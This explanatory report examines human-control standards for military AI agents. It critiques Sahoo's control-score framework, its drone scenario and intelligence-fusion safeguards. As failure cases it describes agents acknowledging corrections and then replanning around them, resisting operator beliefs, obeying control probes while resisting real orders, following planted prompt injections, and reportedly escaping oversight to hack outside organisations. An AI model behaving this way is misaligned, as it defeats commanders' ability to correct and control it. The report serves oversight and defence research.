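# Human-control requirements for military AI agents in intelligence, conventional, cyber and nuclear operations

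## What is a military AI agent, and why might each kind of use need its own rule?

A military AI agent is a software system that accepts a goal in ordinary language, plans the steps to reach it and carries them out with little further prompting. Most current designs connect a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to databases, sensors and other software. Armed forces want agents to sort intelligence, plan operations, propose targets, and defend or attack computer networks. Automation in war predates agents, with ship-mounted air-defence systems that track and target fully automatically entering service in the late 1970s. Since the mid-2010s, diplomats have argued about how much of the decision to use force should stay with people. Agents make that question harder to settle because they determine much of what an order means in practice.

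*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes four standards of human control, whereas much of the debate has looked for one to cover every use. The four are rules on how agents form and report beliefs in intelligence analysis, a minimum score for human control in conventional operations, dependable safe states in cyber operations, and a ban on agent autonomy in nuclear decisions. A safe state is a predefined condition that an agent enters when control fails, meant to stop further harm. The four standards are part of Sahoo's Agentic Military AI Governance Framework (AMAGF), which defines the control score as the lowest of six running measurements. Sahoo gives the four-way division one sentence and no supporting argument, so the case for it has to come from elsewhere, starting with how agents work.

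### From an order to an action

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, describes an AI agent as working in a loop. The language model reads the situation and the operator's instruction and drafts a plan. It then calls a tool, for example to query a database or redirect a sensor. The tool returns an observation, which the model compares with the goal. If the goal is unmet, the model revises the plan and repeats the loop, retaining a memory of earlier steps.

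A tool that only answers queries has no such loop. Until about 2022, language models took an input and returned a single output, and the user chose what to do next (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026, *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*). An agent makes most of those choices itself.

The difference between an agent and a pre-programmed weapon is less obvious, since such a weapon also acts without human approval. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026), a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, distinguishes autonomy from agency. Autonomy is the power to act and decide independently. Agency is the degree to which a system can adapt to reach a goal in a complex environment with little supervision. An automatic gun on a ship has a lot of autonomy but very little agency, because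 its designers fixed in advance what counts as a target and how the gun responds. The paper also cites a 2025 estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of firms claiming to sell agents really did, so the word "agent" in a contract is weak evidence that the product is one.

Sahoo argues that an agent can misinterpret an instruction, which a drone flying between fixed waypoints cannot do, and can accept a correction and then plan around it, which a pre-programmed targeting system cannot do. Sahoo is right about the mechanism, but the contrast makes older systems look better than they were. Operators of conventional automation have also lost track of what their systems were doing, and Sahoo acknowledges that this failure has a partial precedent.

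Davidovic gives an example of an order that earlier systems could hardly have acted on. A commander thinks there is a hostage on one of several trucks and tells the agent to work out which. Suppose the agent takes this order through the loop. It first needs some idea of what would count as evidence, so it might plan to compare every camera and radar feed along the road with a description of the hostage's clothes. Its tool calls fetch those feeds and send a drone to a stretch with poor coverage. Radar puts one vehicle at 45 mph and a camera puts it at 38; the agent treats the two readings as the same truck, seen from different angles and with different delays. Three cameras show a little blue that matches the clothing. The agent then revises its plan, moves the drone off the other trucks to follow this one, and records in its memory which sensors proved reliable on this road. The commander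 receives one answer, with a probability and some reasoning.

The agent has made several decisions that an analyst would once have made: whether the two tracks were one truck, how much weight to give a patch of blue, and when to stop watching the other vehicles. The last decision is hard to revisit because the drone gathered nothing more about those vehicles after it left them. The commander may still have to approve a raid, and in that sense remains in charge, but the approval rests on choices that no person made. Davidovic concludes that human judgement becomes ineffectual in the parts of the kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result) where such agents operate. An enemy can also exploit the loop. Rickli and Knappe describe a reconnaissance agent that reads hidden instructions on a web page and follows them.

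### What human control means

With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each action before the system takes it. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by default while a person watches, ready to intervene. Neither arrangement guarantees that the person has enough information or time to make a difference. *Meaningful human control* requires the person to be informed enough, and involved soon enough, to determine the outcome and bear responsibility for it.

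Air defence shows that a human can be in or on the loop and still have poor control. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, describes the French Crotale system, which automates detection and tracking and gives the operator a limited time to override it. Operators of such systems have nothing useful to do for long stretches, then must act at once, often within a couple of seconds, on the output of a machine they only partly understand. Bode counts these difficulties among the factors in failures where air-defence systems with a human in or on the loop brought down civilian aircraft, including Iran Air 655 in 1988 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020.

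A *decision-support system* informs or recommends, while a person formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces the type back to the 1970s, when engineers wrote the decision rules by hand; developers now train such systems on data, and their outputs range from a fused picture of the battlefield to a ranked list of options. An agent can serve as decision support, but that label doesn't mean it takes no actions. In the truck example, an agent that only informs its commander still moves drones to do so.

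People want human control over military AI agents for several reasons. One is safety, since a person may catch an error that the machine repeats. Another is lawful conduct, because international humanitarian law requires judgements about who is a civilian and how much incidental harm an attack may cause. A third is responsibility. Rickli and Knappe point out that it would be technically difficult to establish for whom an agent had carried out an unlawful attack. The fourth is dignity, the thought that no one should be killed by a process that cannot grasp what a life is worth. If machines became reliably more accurate than soldiers, the safety argument would weaken and might even reverse, but the dignity argument would not change. The dignity argument also applies strongly to a missile strike but hardly at all to an agent that disconnects an infected server. The case for control therefore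 depends on the use, which is some reason to expect the rules to differ too.

### What armed forces plan and what they have fielded

The US Department of Defense has used the name Department of War since September 2025. Its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026) set up seven priority projects. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The strategy also calls for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to test whether a new model responds to orders as its predecessor did. It instructs leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the fit between what a system does and what its users intend. Davidovic reports that, days after the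 strategy's release, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

Agent Network launched on 25 June, starting with military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. Officials state in the Department of War's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, that the network does not autonomously select or strike targets. That is narrower than the January wording allowed. However, this is the buyer's description of the design and doesn't show how the network has worked in use.

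Confirmed use is most common in decision support. Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main command-and-control software, lets users identify targets, weigh responses and track outcomes on one screen (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). A Pentagon official said more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Rickli and Knappe relay reports that Maven, which incorporated Anthropic's language model Claude, proposed hundreds of targets in the 2026 war against Iran and helped US forces strike about a thousand in the first 24 hours. However, a model that ranks targets may or may not be running the full loop. Davidovic, who knew of that campaign, still found it unclear how far agents for fusing battlefield data had progressed in practice.

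Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the commander of Army Cyber Command, said on 12 October 2026 that the command is using agents across missions to secure, defend and attack networks, and that for now all of the work has a human in the loop (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). The command trained the agents in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, before letting them onto the Army's part of the military network. It plans to loosen the restrictions step by step, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, and has not yet decided which actions the agents may take alone.

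Less is documented about military agents outside the United States. Rickli and Knappe found that the Chinese military is exploring cooperation among agents, but could not tell how far Russia, Ukraine or Israel had got. Braga and colleagues at Brazil's aeronautical technology institute have designed an agent system for all three of the country's armed services, though it has not been built or adopted. Its agents would correlate sensor data and suggest countermeasures, but a human would have to approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems. Agents would have the most freedom in administrative work and the least in tactical employment. Braga and colleagues therefore agree with Sahoo that no single setting suits every use, but they divide the uses differently.

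Forecasts about AI agents have quickly become outdated. In April 2026, Rickli and Knappe estimated that fully autonomous cyber attacks were one to three years away, and that weapons run by agents from start to finish without people were more than three years away. By October, The Vanguard USA referred to incidents in which agents from leading AI laboratories had escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations.

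### The four domains side by side

The table compares typical cases. Most cells have exceptions.

| Domain | Can people undo the harm? | Time to decide | Can operators see the effects? | Governing law | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Often, until someone acts on the error | Hours or days for an assessment; seconds when it feeds targeting | Poorly: a false belief looks like a true one | National intelligence law; humanitarian law once the product supports an attack | Indirect, through misread intentions |
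| Conventional operations | Not deaths; some damage and most troop movements | One to three days in a traditional planning cycle; seconds in air defence | Fairly well, less so under jamming | Humanitarian law: distinction, proportionality, precautions | Moderate to high |
| Cyber operations | Sometimes: backups restore data, but nobody can recall a leaked secret | Less than a second to minutes once agents act at machine speed | Poorly: effects can spread to networks nobody is watching | Humanitarian law in armed conflict; otherwise sovereignty and non-intervention, whose application states dispute | Moderate to high: spying can look like preparation for attack |
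| Nuclear decisions | No | Minutes, if warning systems report an attack | Hardly: warnings may be false, and the effects come too late to correct anything | Humanitarian law and the UN Charter | Extreme |

The table's rows help explain why the proposal gives each use its own rule. An intelligence error does harm by misleading people, so it makes sense for the rule to cover confidence, sources and disagreement. In conventional operations, a commander can usually see what is happening and has time to correct it, and a running control score is useful only under those conditions. In cyber operations, the agent may act faster than its supervisor can follow and its effects may be out of sight, so much depends on what it does when it loses contact. A nuclear decision has the worst entry in nearly every column and leaves no chance to learn from mistakes.

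Separate rules for each domain are hard to apply because agents work across domains. Agent Network processes intelligence and produces targeting options. Maven began as an intelligence tool and now handles force disposition and munitions stocks. An agent that sorts satellite images may contribute to a nuclear warning. If the requirements differ by domain, a commander who finds the conventional rule burdensome has a strong incentive to describe the same software as an analytical aid. This is the best reason for a single general rule based on consequences rather than labels: a person must make an informed and timely decision before any step that could cause grave, irreversible harm. Such a rule would apply to an agent wherever it was used, and it would be easier to teach and negotiate.

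Something like a general rule already exists, and its record is discouraging. Bode finds that several international initiatives share a commitment to human control or oversight but don't agree on what quality of control satisfies it. Military practice has filled the gap, and in air defence it leaves a couple of seconds for human control. Wood and colleagues argue that objections to one kind of military AI often don't apply to another, so regulators should name the system and the task rather than rely on a general rule. Their advice requires finer distinctions than the four domains, since a translation program and a program that nominates targets can both count as intelligence work.

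Domain rules are therefore worth having only where the domain changes what a person must be able to do, whether that is questioning a belief, correcting a unit, halting a process or declining to delegate at all. They could supplement a general rule. An agent whose output feeds another domain would then have to meet the stricter of the two domains' requirements.

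## Can human control over a running agent be measured?

Control requirements that differ by domain are useful only if someone can tell, while an agent is running, whether people can still meet them. Sahoo proposes treating control as a quantity that rises and falls during a mission. Engineers decide at design time whether a human is in the loop, but Sahoo would have the commander ask during the mission how good control is at that moment and whether it is good enough for the agent's next action. The air-defence failures are a strong argument for asking, since operators there stayed in or on the loop on paper after they had lost control in practice.

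### How the framework works

AMAGF starts from six ways of losing control, illustrated here with a group of surveillance drones. In *interpretive divergence*, a drone takes an order to mean something the commander did not intend, perhaps because an enemy has planted misleading reports. In *correction absorption*, it acknowledges a correction but replans so that its behaviour barely changes. In *belief resistance*, it has gathered so much evidence for its own picture of events that the operator can no longer change that picture. In *commitment irreversibility*, many small, individually authorised steps add up to something nobody can undo. In *state divergence*, the operator's picture of what the drone is doing is out of date, so corrections no longer fit the situation. In *cascade severance*, one compromised drone behaves oddly, and its neighbours turn defensive and become harder to correct.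 Their behaviour then looks odd to other drones, which react the same way, and the commander loses control of the whole formation although each drone reacted sensibly.

Sahoo's remedies are preventive, detective and corrective. Prevention begins before deployment, when operators write down typical orders and exactly what they mean by them. A red team (testers who play the enemy) surrounds those orders with false reports and spoofed sensor data, and evaluators compare what the agent does with what the operators meant. Other tests check that corrections change the agent's behaviour. During missions, the preventive measures are a limit on irreversible actions, regular checkpoints at which the agent summarises its beliefs and plans, and the Epistemic Governance Architecture, a set of requirements for how an agent reports confidence, traces sources, flags disagreement and defers to its operator.

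The detective part consists of the control score, which the commander watches on a dashboard, and *control probes*. A probe is a small, harmless order, such as turning a secondary sensor slightly, that tests whether the agent still responds. The agent must be unable to tell probes from real orders, or it could obey the probes and resist the real orders. The corrective part restricts the agent as the score falls. Software outside the agent enforces these restrictions so that the agent's reasoning cannot bypass them. Operators can also delete the agent's disputed beliefs and have it rebuild them from approved sources, or remove unresponsive drones from the formation. Any incident in which the score drops below 0.6 must be reviewed.

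Five actors share the work. Developers build the mechanisms into the agent, and procurement agencies specify them and verify them before buying. Commanders set budgets and respond to alerts. National regulators set standards and audit compliance, and international bodies develop norms. With the work divided this way, a review of an agent that ignored a correction could establish whether the developer built it badly, the agency tested it badly or the commander overlooked a warning.

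### Six scores and their minimum

Each failure has its own component score, from 0 for no control to 1 for full control.

| Component | Formula | Alert if below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation, n₁ | 1 − the average of d(intended meaning, actual meaning) over N test orders | 0.7 |
| Correction, n₂ | CIR ÷ target CIR, at most 1, where CIR (Correction Impact Ratio) = actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change | 0.6 |
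| Belief, n₃ | 1 − EDI ÷ maximum EDI, at least 0, where EDI (Epistemic Divergence Index) = the largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in any key assessment | 0.6 |
| Irreversibility, n₄ | 1 − I_C ÷ I_B, at least 0, where I_C = the summed irreversibility scores of all actions so far and I_B = the budget | 0.3 |
| Synchronisation, n₅ | 1 − time since the last confirmed checkpoint ÷ maximum time, at least 0 | 0.5 |
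| Swarm coherence, n₆ | agents that answered the latest probe correctly and are acting on their last confirmed orders ÷ all agents | 0.7 |

In the first formula, d is a "semantic distance" between two meanings, from 0 (identical) to 1. If an operator is 50% confident that a truck carries a rocket launcher and the agent is 90% confident, the belief gap is 0.4. Every action has an irreversibility score from 0 (a database query) to 1 (transmitting permission to release a weapon). The commander sets the budget for the total of these scores, and when the total reaches that limit, the agent must pause until a person authorises it again.

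The Control Quality Score at any time t is the lowest of the six:

CQS(t) = min(n₁(t), n₂(t), n₃(t), n₄(t), n₅(t), n₆(t))

With a control score above 0.8, the mission continues under routine monitoring. From 0.6 to 0.8, monitoring is elevated and the commander adds checkpoints and probes. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent has restricted autonomy. It may take only reversible actions, its irreversibility budget is frozen, and it must synchronise before starting anything new. Between 0.2 and 0.4, it has minimal autonomy and may protect itself and hold position, with explicit permission for each action. Below 0.2, it enters a safe state by returning to base, holding position or powering down, options that suit a drone better than a program inside a network.

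Sahoo works through an invented mission in which eight drones watch a contested river crossing, with a checkpoint every 15 minutes. Sahoo did not run any drones or agents, and chose the numbers to show how the parts fit together.

| Minute | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | n₅ | n₆ | CQS | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | Normal |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.64 | Elevated |
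| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.58 | Restricted |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 | Elevated |
| 45 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.86 | Normal |

At minute 23, an enemy introduces false sensor data suggesting a valuable target near the crossing. Three drones become confident of a target that the operator has not endorsed, and the belief score falls. Five minutes later, the commander tells the drones to disregard the target. Two comply, but the third acknowledges the order and then moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The drones are then restricted to reversible actions. At minute 33, the commander resets the third drone's beliefs about the target, and an audit traces them to the compromised feed. Sahoo describes all the components as recovered and the mission as back to normal by minute 45, after a scheduled checkpoint. The table leaves the minute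 45 row blank because Sahoo gives only the overall score.

### Checking the arithmetic

The overall score of 0.86 at minute 45 does not follow from the formulas. It requires every component to be at least 0.86, but n₄ was 0.71 at minute 33. Irreversibility scores are never negative, so their total cannot fall, and n₄ cannot rise under a fixed budget. Sahoo gives each drone an individual budget of 5.0, so reaching 0.86 would require the total to fall from about 1.45 to 0.70 or less, or the commander to raise the budget above 10. AMAGF lets commanders replenish budgets, but the narrative includes no replenishment. Without one, the overall score at minute 45 could be no higher than 0.71, and the drones would still be under elevated monitoring.

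The correction score is calculated against a target that appears to change. At minutes 0 and 33 the score equals the raw ratio (0.92 and 0.88), which implies a target of 1. At minute 28 a ratio of 0.4 becomes a score of 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. Had the target stayed at 1, the overall score at minute 28 would have been 0.40, on the edge of minimal autonomy. Swarm coherence also stays at 1.00 while one drone in eight is not acting on its orders, although the formula gives 0.875.

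A more serious design problem is that an agent could lose most of its freedom while in perfect contact with its commander, on a mission going exactly to plan. Restricted autonomy begins when any component falls below 0.6, and n₄, the share of the budget remaining, does so once the agent has used 40% of its budget. The budget then freezes, and the agent cannot use the other 60% unless the commander steps in. The dashboard's budget alert, set at 0.3, would come too late to be useful. The remaining budget is a poor measure of how well anyone is in control, so it would be better to enforce the budget separately and leave it out of the score.

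Synchronisation has a similar problem. If the commander sets the maximum time to 15 minutes, matching the interval between checkpoints, the agent enters its safe state 12 minutes after each checkpoint. To keep synchronisation above 0.8 throughout the interval, the commander must set the maximum above 75 minutes, and the operator could miss several checkpoints in that time.

These faults matter because the score is supposed to determine what an armed system may do, though none is hard to fix and an illustration need not be exact. A reader can find them by working through the example by hand, and a trial would probably have revealed them quickly.

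### Measuring meaning and behaviour

Interpretation is the hardest component to measure because it depends heavily on d, which Sahoo leaves undefined. The common method converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. This method handles negation poorly. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a sentence about grants that may be available, one with the words "very well" added, and finds a similarity of 0.96. Negating one version raises the similarity to 0.98. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces the problem to encoders learning a word's meaning from the words around it, and reports that further training on purpose-made examples reduces it significantly. Even so, the measure is a poor basis for a safety threshold because it might rate "engage the convoy" and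 "do not engage the convoy" as nearly identical.

A safer method would be to break each order into parts that an evaluator can check, such as the area, permitted targets, time limit and prohibitions, and to treat any breach of a prohibition as a complete failure. People can do this in tests before deployment, but not every minute of a mission. Sahoo does not explain how a test result becomes a live reading, though n₁ drifts from 0.95 to 0.91 during the scenario. The Agent Stability Index in *Agent Drift* (2026) comes closer to continuous measurement. It combines 12 measures, including the similarity of an agent's outputs over time and changes in its chains of reasoning and choice of tools. However, these measures compare the agent with its own past, so an agent that consistently misread its orders from the start would look stable.

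Behaviour is easier to observe, but the correction ratio needs at least three changes. Sahoo defines the change in behaviour as a distance, without direction, so a drone ordered 10 km north that flies 10 km south would score 1. The formula also sets no time limit for the change. Finally, it has no baseline, so if the drone was about to leave the area anyway, its departure would still count as an effect of the correction.

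Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, show how a baseline helps. They gave agents built on six language models 165 website tasks. About 60% of the way through each task, they sent a message that added a requirement, corrected a mistaken one or withdrew one. They then compared each run with a matched baseline run in which the agent never received the message. When the message corrected a mistake, most of the uninterrupted agents almost never reached the right result, so success was good evidence that the correction had worked. When it withdrew a requirement, the uninterrupted agents reached the right result much more often, so success was weaker evidence. After an added requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, finished about 55% of tasks within 30 further actions and the weakest about 23%. Most of the adaptation came within the first ten actions.

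Newer models have since replaced these, and failure on a shopping site may reflect incompetence rather than resistance to correction. The distinction may not matter much to a commander in the moment, but it matters a great deal when fixing the agent, because a belief reset won't help an agent that understood the order but could not carry it out.

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) describes a rule as suited to enforcement during operation if the system can observe the relevant event before it happens, the rule gives a determinate answer, stopping the action is tolerable, and a later review would come too late. A cap on irreversible actions and a synchronisation clock can meet these conditions. Interpretation mostly can't, because the system would have to observe meaning. The belief score can be distorted because an operator can close the gap simply by adopting the agent's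 confidence. This distortion matters most in intelligence analysis.

### Pricing what cannot be undone

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) cites Sahoo's version of the irreversibility budget and argues that adding up scores suits a few closely supervised agents but not a dense fleet. Mohammadi simulated 50 purchasing agents, each free to place orders of up to $50,000, for an owner willing to risk $250,000 in total. A price alert made buying attractive to all of them at once. Checks on individual orders approved every purchase, and the fleet exceeded the owner's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. A shared budget kept every run within the limit. Before each purchase, it reserved an estimate of the loss set high enough that the real loss would exceed it only 5% of the time. When the reserved amounts were halved, 32% of runs broke the limit.

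AMAGF also has a shared budget, so it would catch some of this. Sahoo's eight drones have a collective limit of 25.0, which they would reach after using about 3.1 each, well below their individual limit of 5.0. But AMAGF is weaker than Mohammadi's scheme in two ways. Sahoo's agent pauses only after the action that brings the total to the budget has happened. The agent also keeps the running total itself, whereas Mohammadi has a trusted system outside the agent set each charge, and that system gives any action it cannot identify the highest charge among the types that might fit.

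Mohammadi's own design fails in a way that is relevant to the drones. When the shared alert also made purchases harder to reverse, so that agents could recover only 25% of their value instead of 75%, simply adding up the charges let the fleet exceed the limit in 59% of runs while the ledger still showed it as safe. Correcting the charges helped only if detection was almost instant. The simulation models commerce with invented prices, but its central assumption looks realistic. In public test data that Mohammadi analysed, a single planted instruction led an average of 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same external action. False sensor data could similarly lead a formation of drones to make the same serious mistake.

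A score between 0 and 1 also needs a defined meaning. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates actions that change nothing, actions with an exact inverse, actions that can only be compensated for, and actions with no remedy. Moving a drone back is an exact inverse, while apologising for disclosing a location is at best compensation. Sahoo's sum treats ten actions scored 0.1 as equal to one scored 1, and a budget of 5.0 would allow several weapon releases, so the sum is unsuitable as the only limit on lethal force.

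### The lowest score or the average?

Sahoo uses the lowest of the six component scores because control is only as good as its weakest part. The scenario gives this choice some support. At minute 23, with three drones treating a false target as real, the plain average of the six scores is 0.87, which would leave the mission at normal. At minute 28 the average is 0.78, which would still let the drones take irreversible actions while one of them was evading an order.

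A rival measure, based on an average, can pass a weapon despite weak human control on one dimension. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) score human control over cyber weapons on five dimensions: how well the state understands the weapon, how well it can predict, override and later audit it, and how much time it has to intervene. Override has the greatest weight, at 30%. Under their illustrative settings, a weapon needs a total of 0.875 to pass against a target with an 85% chance of being civilian. They acknowledge that a system with only 0.60 for override and perfect scores elsewhere passes with 0.88, although their own standard for override is about 0.93. They therefore also require a separate check of every dimension, after which the average adds little.

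The minimum has its own weaknesses. It discards every component but the lowest. Sahoo claims that the score at minute 28 reflected the "compound effect" of belief resistance and correction absorption, but 0.58 is the belief score alone, and it would have been the same if every correction had worked perfectly. Random error in the six measurements also tends to make the lowest one too low, and a commander who receives frequent false alarms may learn to ignore them. Some of the components are themselves averages, which can hide individual failures. An agent that understands 95 test orders perfectly and inverts the other five gets 0.95 for interpretation. Losing one drone in eight leaves swarm coherence at 0.875, well within the normal range.

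The minimum is still the better of the two for triggering restrictions, because a good score on one component should not offset a failure on another. Separate limits for each component would be better still, because they would show the commander what had gone wrong and nobody would have to decide that 0.6 for interpretation is as bad as 0.6 for synchronisation. The single number would then be mainly for reporting.

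### The operator's side of control

Most of Sahoo's components measure the agent or the link to it, and none measures whether the operator is paying attention. A commander who confirms every checkpoint without reading it keeps synchronisation fresh, and the score stays high.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which participants checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. With a standard display of the agent's steps, they missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A better dashboard could likewise make a commander more confident without giving them more control. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) examines workload by modelling a reviewer whose attention declines with each request. In this model, a system that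 asks for approval 500 times a day may be less safe than one that asks five times. This result comes from a model, not a study of people, but it raises the concern that AMAGF could weaken oversight, because it responds to falling control by sending the operator more checkpoints and alerts.

Other work suggests what to measure. For agents in finance, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long people take to approve an action, how often they reject one, and how long they need to regain competent control after a handover. It also recommends testing whether reviewers notice proposals that look harmless but are wrong, and blocking those proposals before they take effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) would use such missed errors to trigger a break, a change of duties or retraining. These tests are similar to Sahoo's control probes,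 but they test the person instead of the machine. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), an experiment on partially automated driving, combines measures of what drivers do with questionnaires about the control they experience. A seventh component for the operator could use such methods, but the measurements would have to come from exercises because planting errors during a real attack would be reckless.

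Some critics would look beyond both the operator and the agent. CSIS's *Lost in Definition*, a brief from a Washington think tank, says defence agencies should assess how an agent changes an organisation's decisions, authority and accountability, as well as what the system can do. For example, a staff might stop producing its own options because the agent's arrive first, and Sahoo's dashboard would not show the change. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) objects to the goal of human control itself. It argues that it is paradoxical to pursue autonomous systems and then limit them so that people can supervise them directly, and it prefers the term "command". But a commander who delegates still needs to know whether orders take effect, so this is a better argument against constant supervision than against measurement.

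### What a minimum score would need

Adjusting an agent's freedom by degrees has support beyond Sahoo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent developers moving from a simple choice between approving and rejecting to a set of tools that operators select according to a task's length and stakes. This support does not depend on any particular score.

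Sahoo acknowledges that the six metrics still need calibration against data and that the combined demands on operators need testing. Adversaries could also degrade the score to force agents into reduced autonomy.

Sahoo calls for a minimum score in conventional operations but gives no number for it, or for any other domain. The five response bands are the same for every use, and the paper doesn't show that 0.6 is safe for a surveillance drone, let alone for an agent proposing targets. Testers could check this by running exercises with planted false data and jammed links, logging the score's components, and recording whether each order to stop or change course took effect in time. If orders failed one time in 50 at a score of 0.8 and one time in five at 0.6, an armed force could debate which failure rate to accept for a given use.

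## What control should be required when agents analyse intelligence?

An agent that analyses intelligence can do harm even when it obeys every order, because people act on what it reports. Its work has four tasks. In collection, it chooses where to point sensors and which databases to search. In fusion, it decides which records describe the same thing. In assessment, it works out what the combined information means. In target nomination, it proposes a person, vehicle or building for attack.

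Davidovic gives examples of what a language model could add. In one, a drone detects four vehicles, a patrol reports a small convoy, and an intercepted fuel request implies a different number of trucks. Older fusion software would probably display the most confident reading, whereas an agent could treat the mismatch as a clue. An agent could also connect a patrol's note about vehicles gathering near a tree line at dusk with heat readings from the night before, and warn of a threat before any analyst had tagged the data. Her examples involve Lattice, a command-and-control product from the US defence firm Anduril, although she knows of no public evidence that Lattice runs on a language model.

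Each task limits the information available to the next. If the agent wrongly merges two trucks during fusion, the commander's file will show only one, and even a careful reading won't reveal the other. The form of the output also matters. In its *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239* to the United Nations, AutoNorms, a Danish-based research project, warns that systems that recommend actions restrict the options a person considers, and that they can cause anchoring, in which an initial figure pulls later estimates towards it.

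### One false report in three places

For intelligence work, Sahoo's Epistemic Governance Architecture (EGA) requires agents to calibrate their confidence, flag disagreement, trace sources, defer to the operator and recover from bad sources.

In a hypothetical case, an enemy officer feeds an informant a false story that a warehouse is a command post. The informant's handler files a report. A partner country's intelligence service, which pays the same informant, sends its own version without naming him. The informant also tells a friend, and a listening station intercepts the friend's phone call about it. The AI agent now has three documents of different kinds from different organisations, all repeating the same false story.

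Suppose the agent previously gave the warehouse a 10% chance of being a command post, and that a report like these is six times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each independent report multiplies the odds by six. The table shows how much the agent's estimate depends on whether it notices that the reports share an origin. The last column uses the scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

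| How the agent treats the reports | Odds | Probability | US term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent reports | 216 to 9 | 96% | Almost certain |
| One discarded, two still independent | 36 to 9 | 80% | Between likely and very likely |
| Three copies of one report | 6 to 9 | 40% | Unlikely |
| All worthless | 1 to 9 | 10% | Very unlikely |

Calibration would not prevent the mistake. An agent is calibrated if about 96% of the claims it rates at 96% prove true. That is an average, so an agent could pass a calibration test on honest, independent reports and still be almost certain about the warehouse. Sahoo asks procurement agencies to test the EGA with contaminated information, which would help if the testers thought of this trick. Analysts also never learn whether some of their judgements were right, so those cases can't be used for calibration.

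Requiring the agent to flag disagreement is more useful. If the operator has entered a patrol's report that families collect food at the warehouse, and three other reports conflict with it, the agent must show the conflict, present the evidence and ask for guidance. It may not discount the patrol's report without telling the operator just because the other reports outnumber it. But an operator who has read only those three reports will probably agree with the agent, leaving no disagreement to flag.

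Source tracing matters most here, and it needs to go further than Sahoo takes it. The EGA tags each belief with the sensor feeds, reports and reasoning steps behind it. For the warehouse, the tag could list three documents and suggest strong corroboration even if all three came from one source. The tag must therefore trace each report to the person or sensor that made the original observation, and the agent must count origins instead of documents. Partner services often protect their sources, so the agent sometimes won't be able to tell whether reports share an origin. It should then report both figures, 40% if they do and 96% if they don't.

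The same gap would undermine recovery after the informant is exposed. The agent must then quarantine every assessment that depends on him and rebuild it from sound sources. If the tags connect him only to his handler's report, the agent removes only that report and remains 80% confident. Sahoo notes that an enemy could also fake evidence against a good source to trigger a reset that destroys accurate knowledge, so the agent should store quarantined beliefs where an analyst can restore them.

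Deference to the operator works well here because her doubts are justified. She can set the probability at 40%, and the agent must use that figure unless doing so would breach a hard-coded safety constraint.

### What human analysts already have to do

Much of this would be familiar to an American intelligence analyst. ODNI's directive sets nine standards of analytic tradecraft, though it does not mention AI. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including possible deception. They must explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, consider alternative explanations, and say when a judgement has changed. The Director of National Intelligence reapproved the standards in June 2023, according to the intelligence agencies' web page *IC Analytic Standards*. A companion directive covers sourcing, and GovCIO Media's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source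 Intelligence* describes stricter rules for citing public and commercial data.

The EGA's main addition is that it applies before anyone writes a report. ODNI's standards govern analytic products, which an agency can review, but an AI agent may act on a belief by redirecting a drone without producing one. Tags on individual beliefs also let the agent find everything that depended on the informant, including assessments that never reached a finished report. The requirements for deference and rebuilding have no real counterpart in the directive, because analysts cannot forget information on command.

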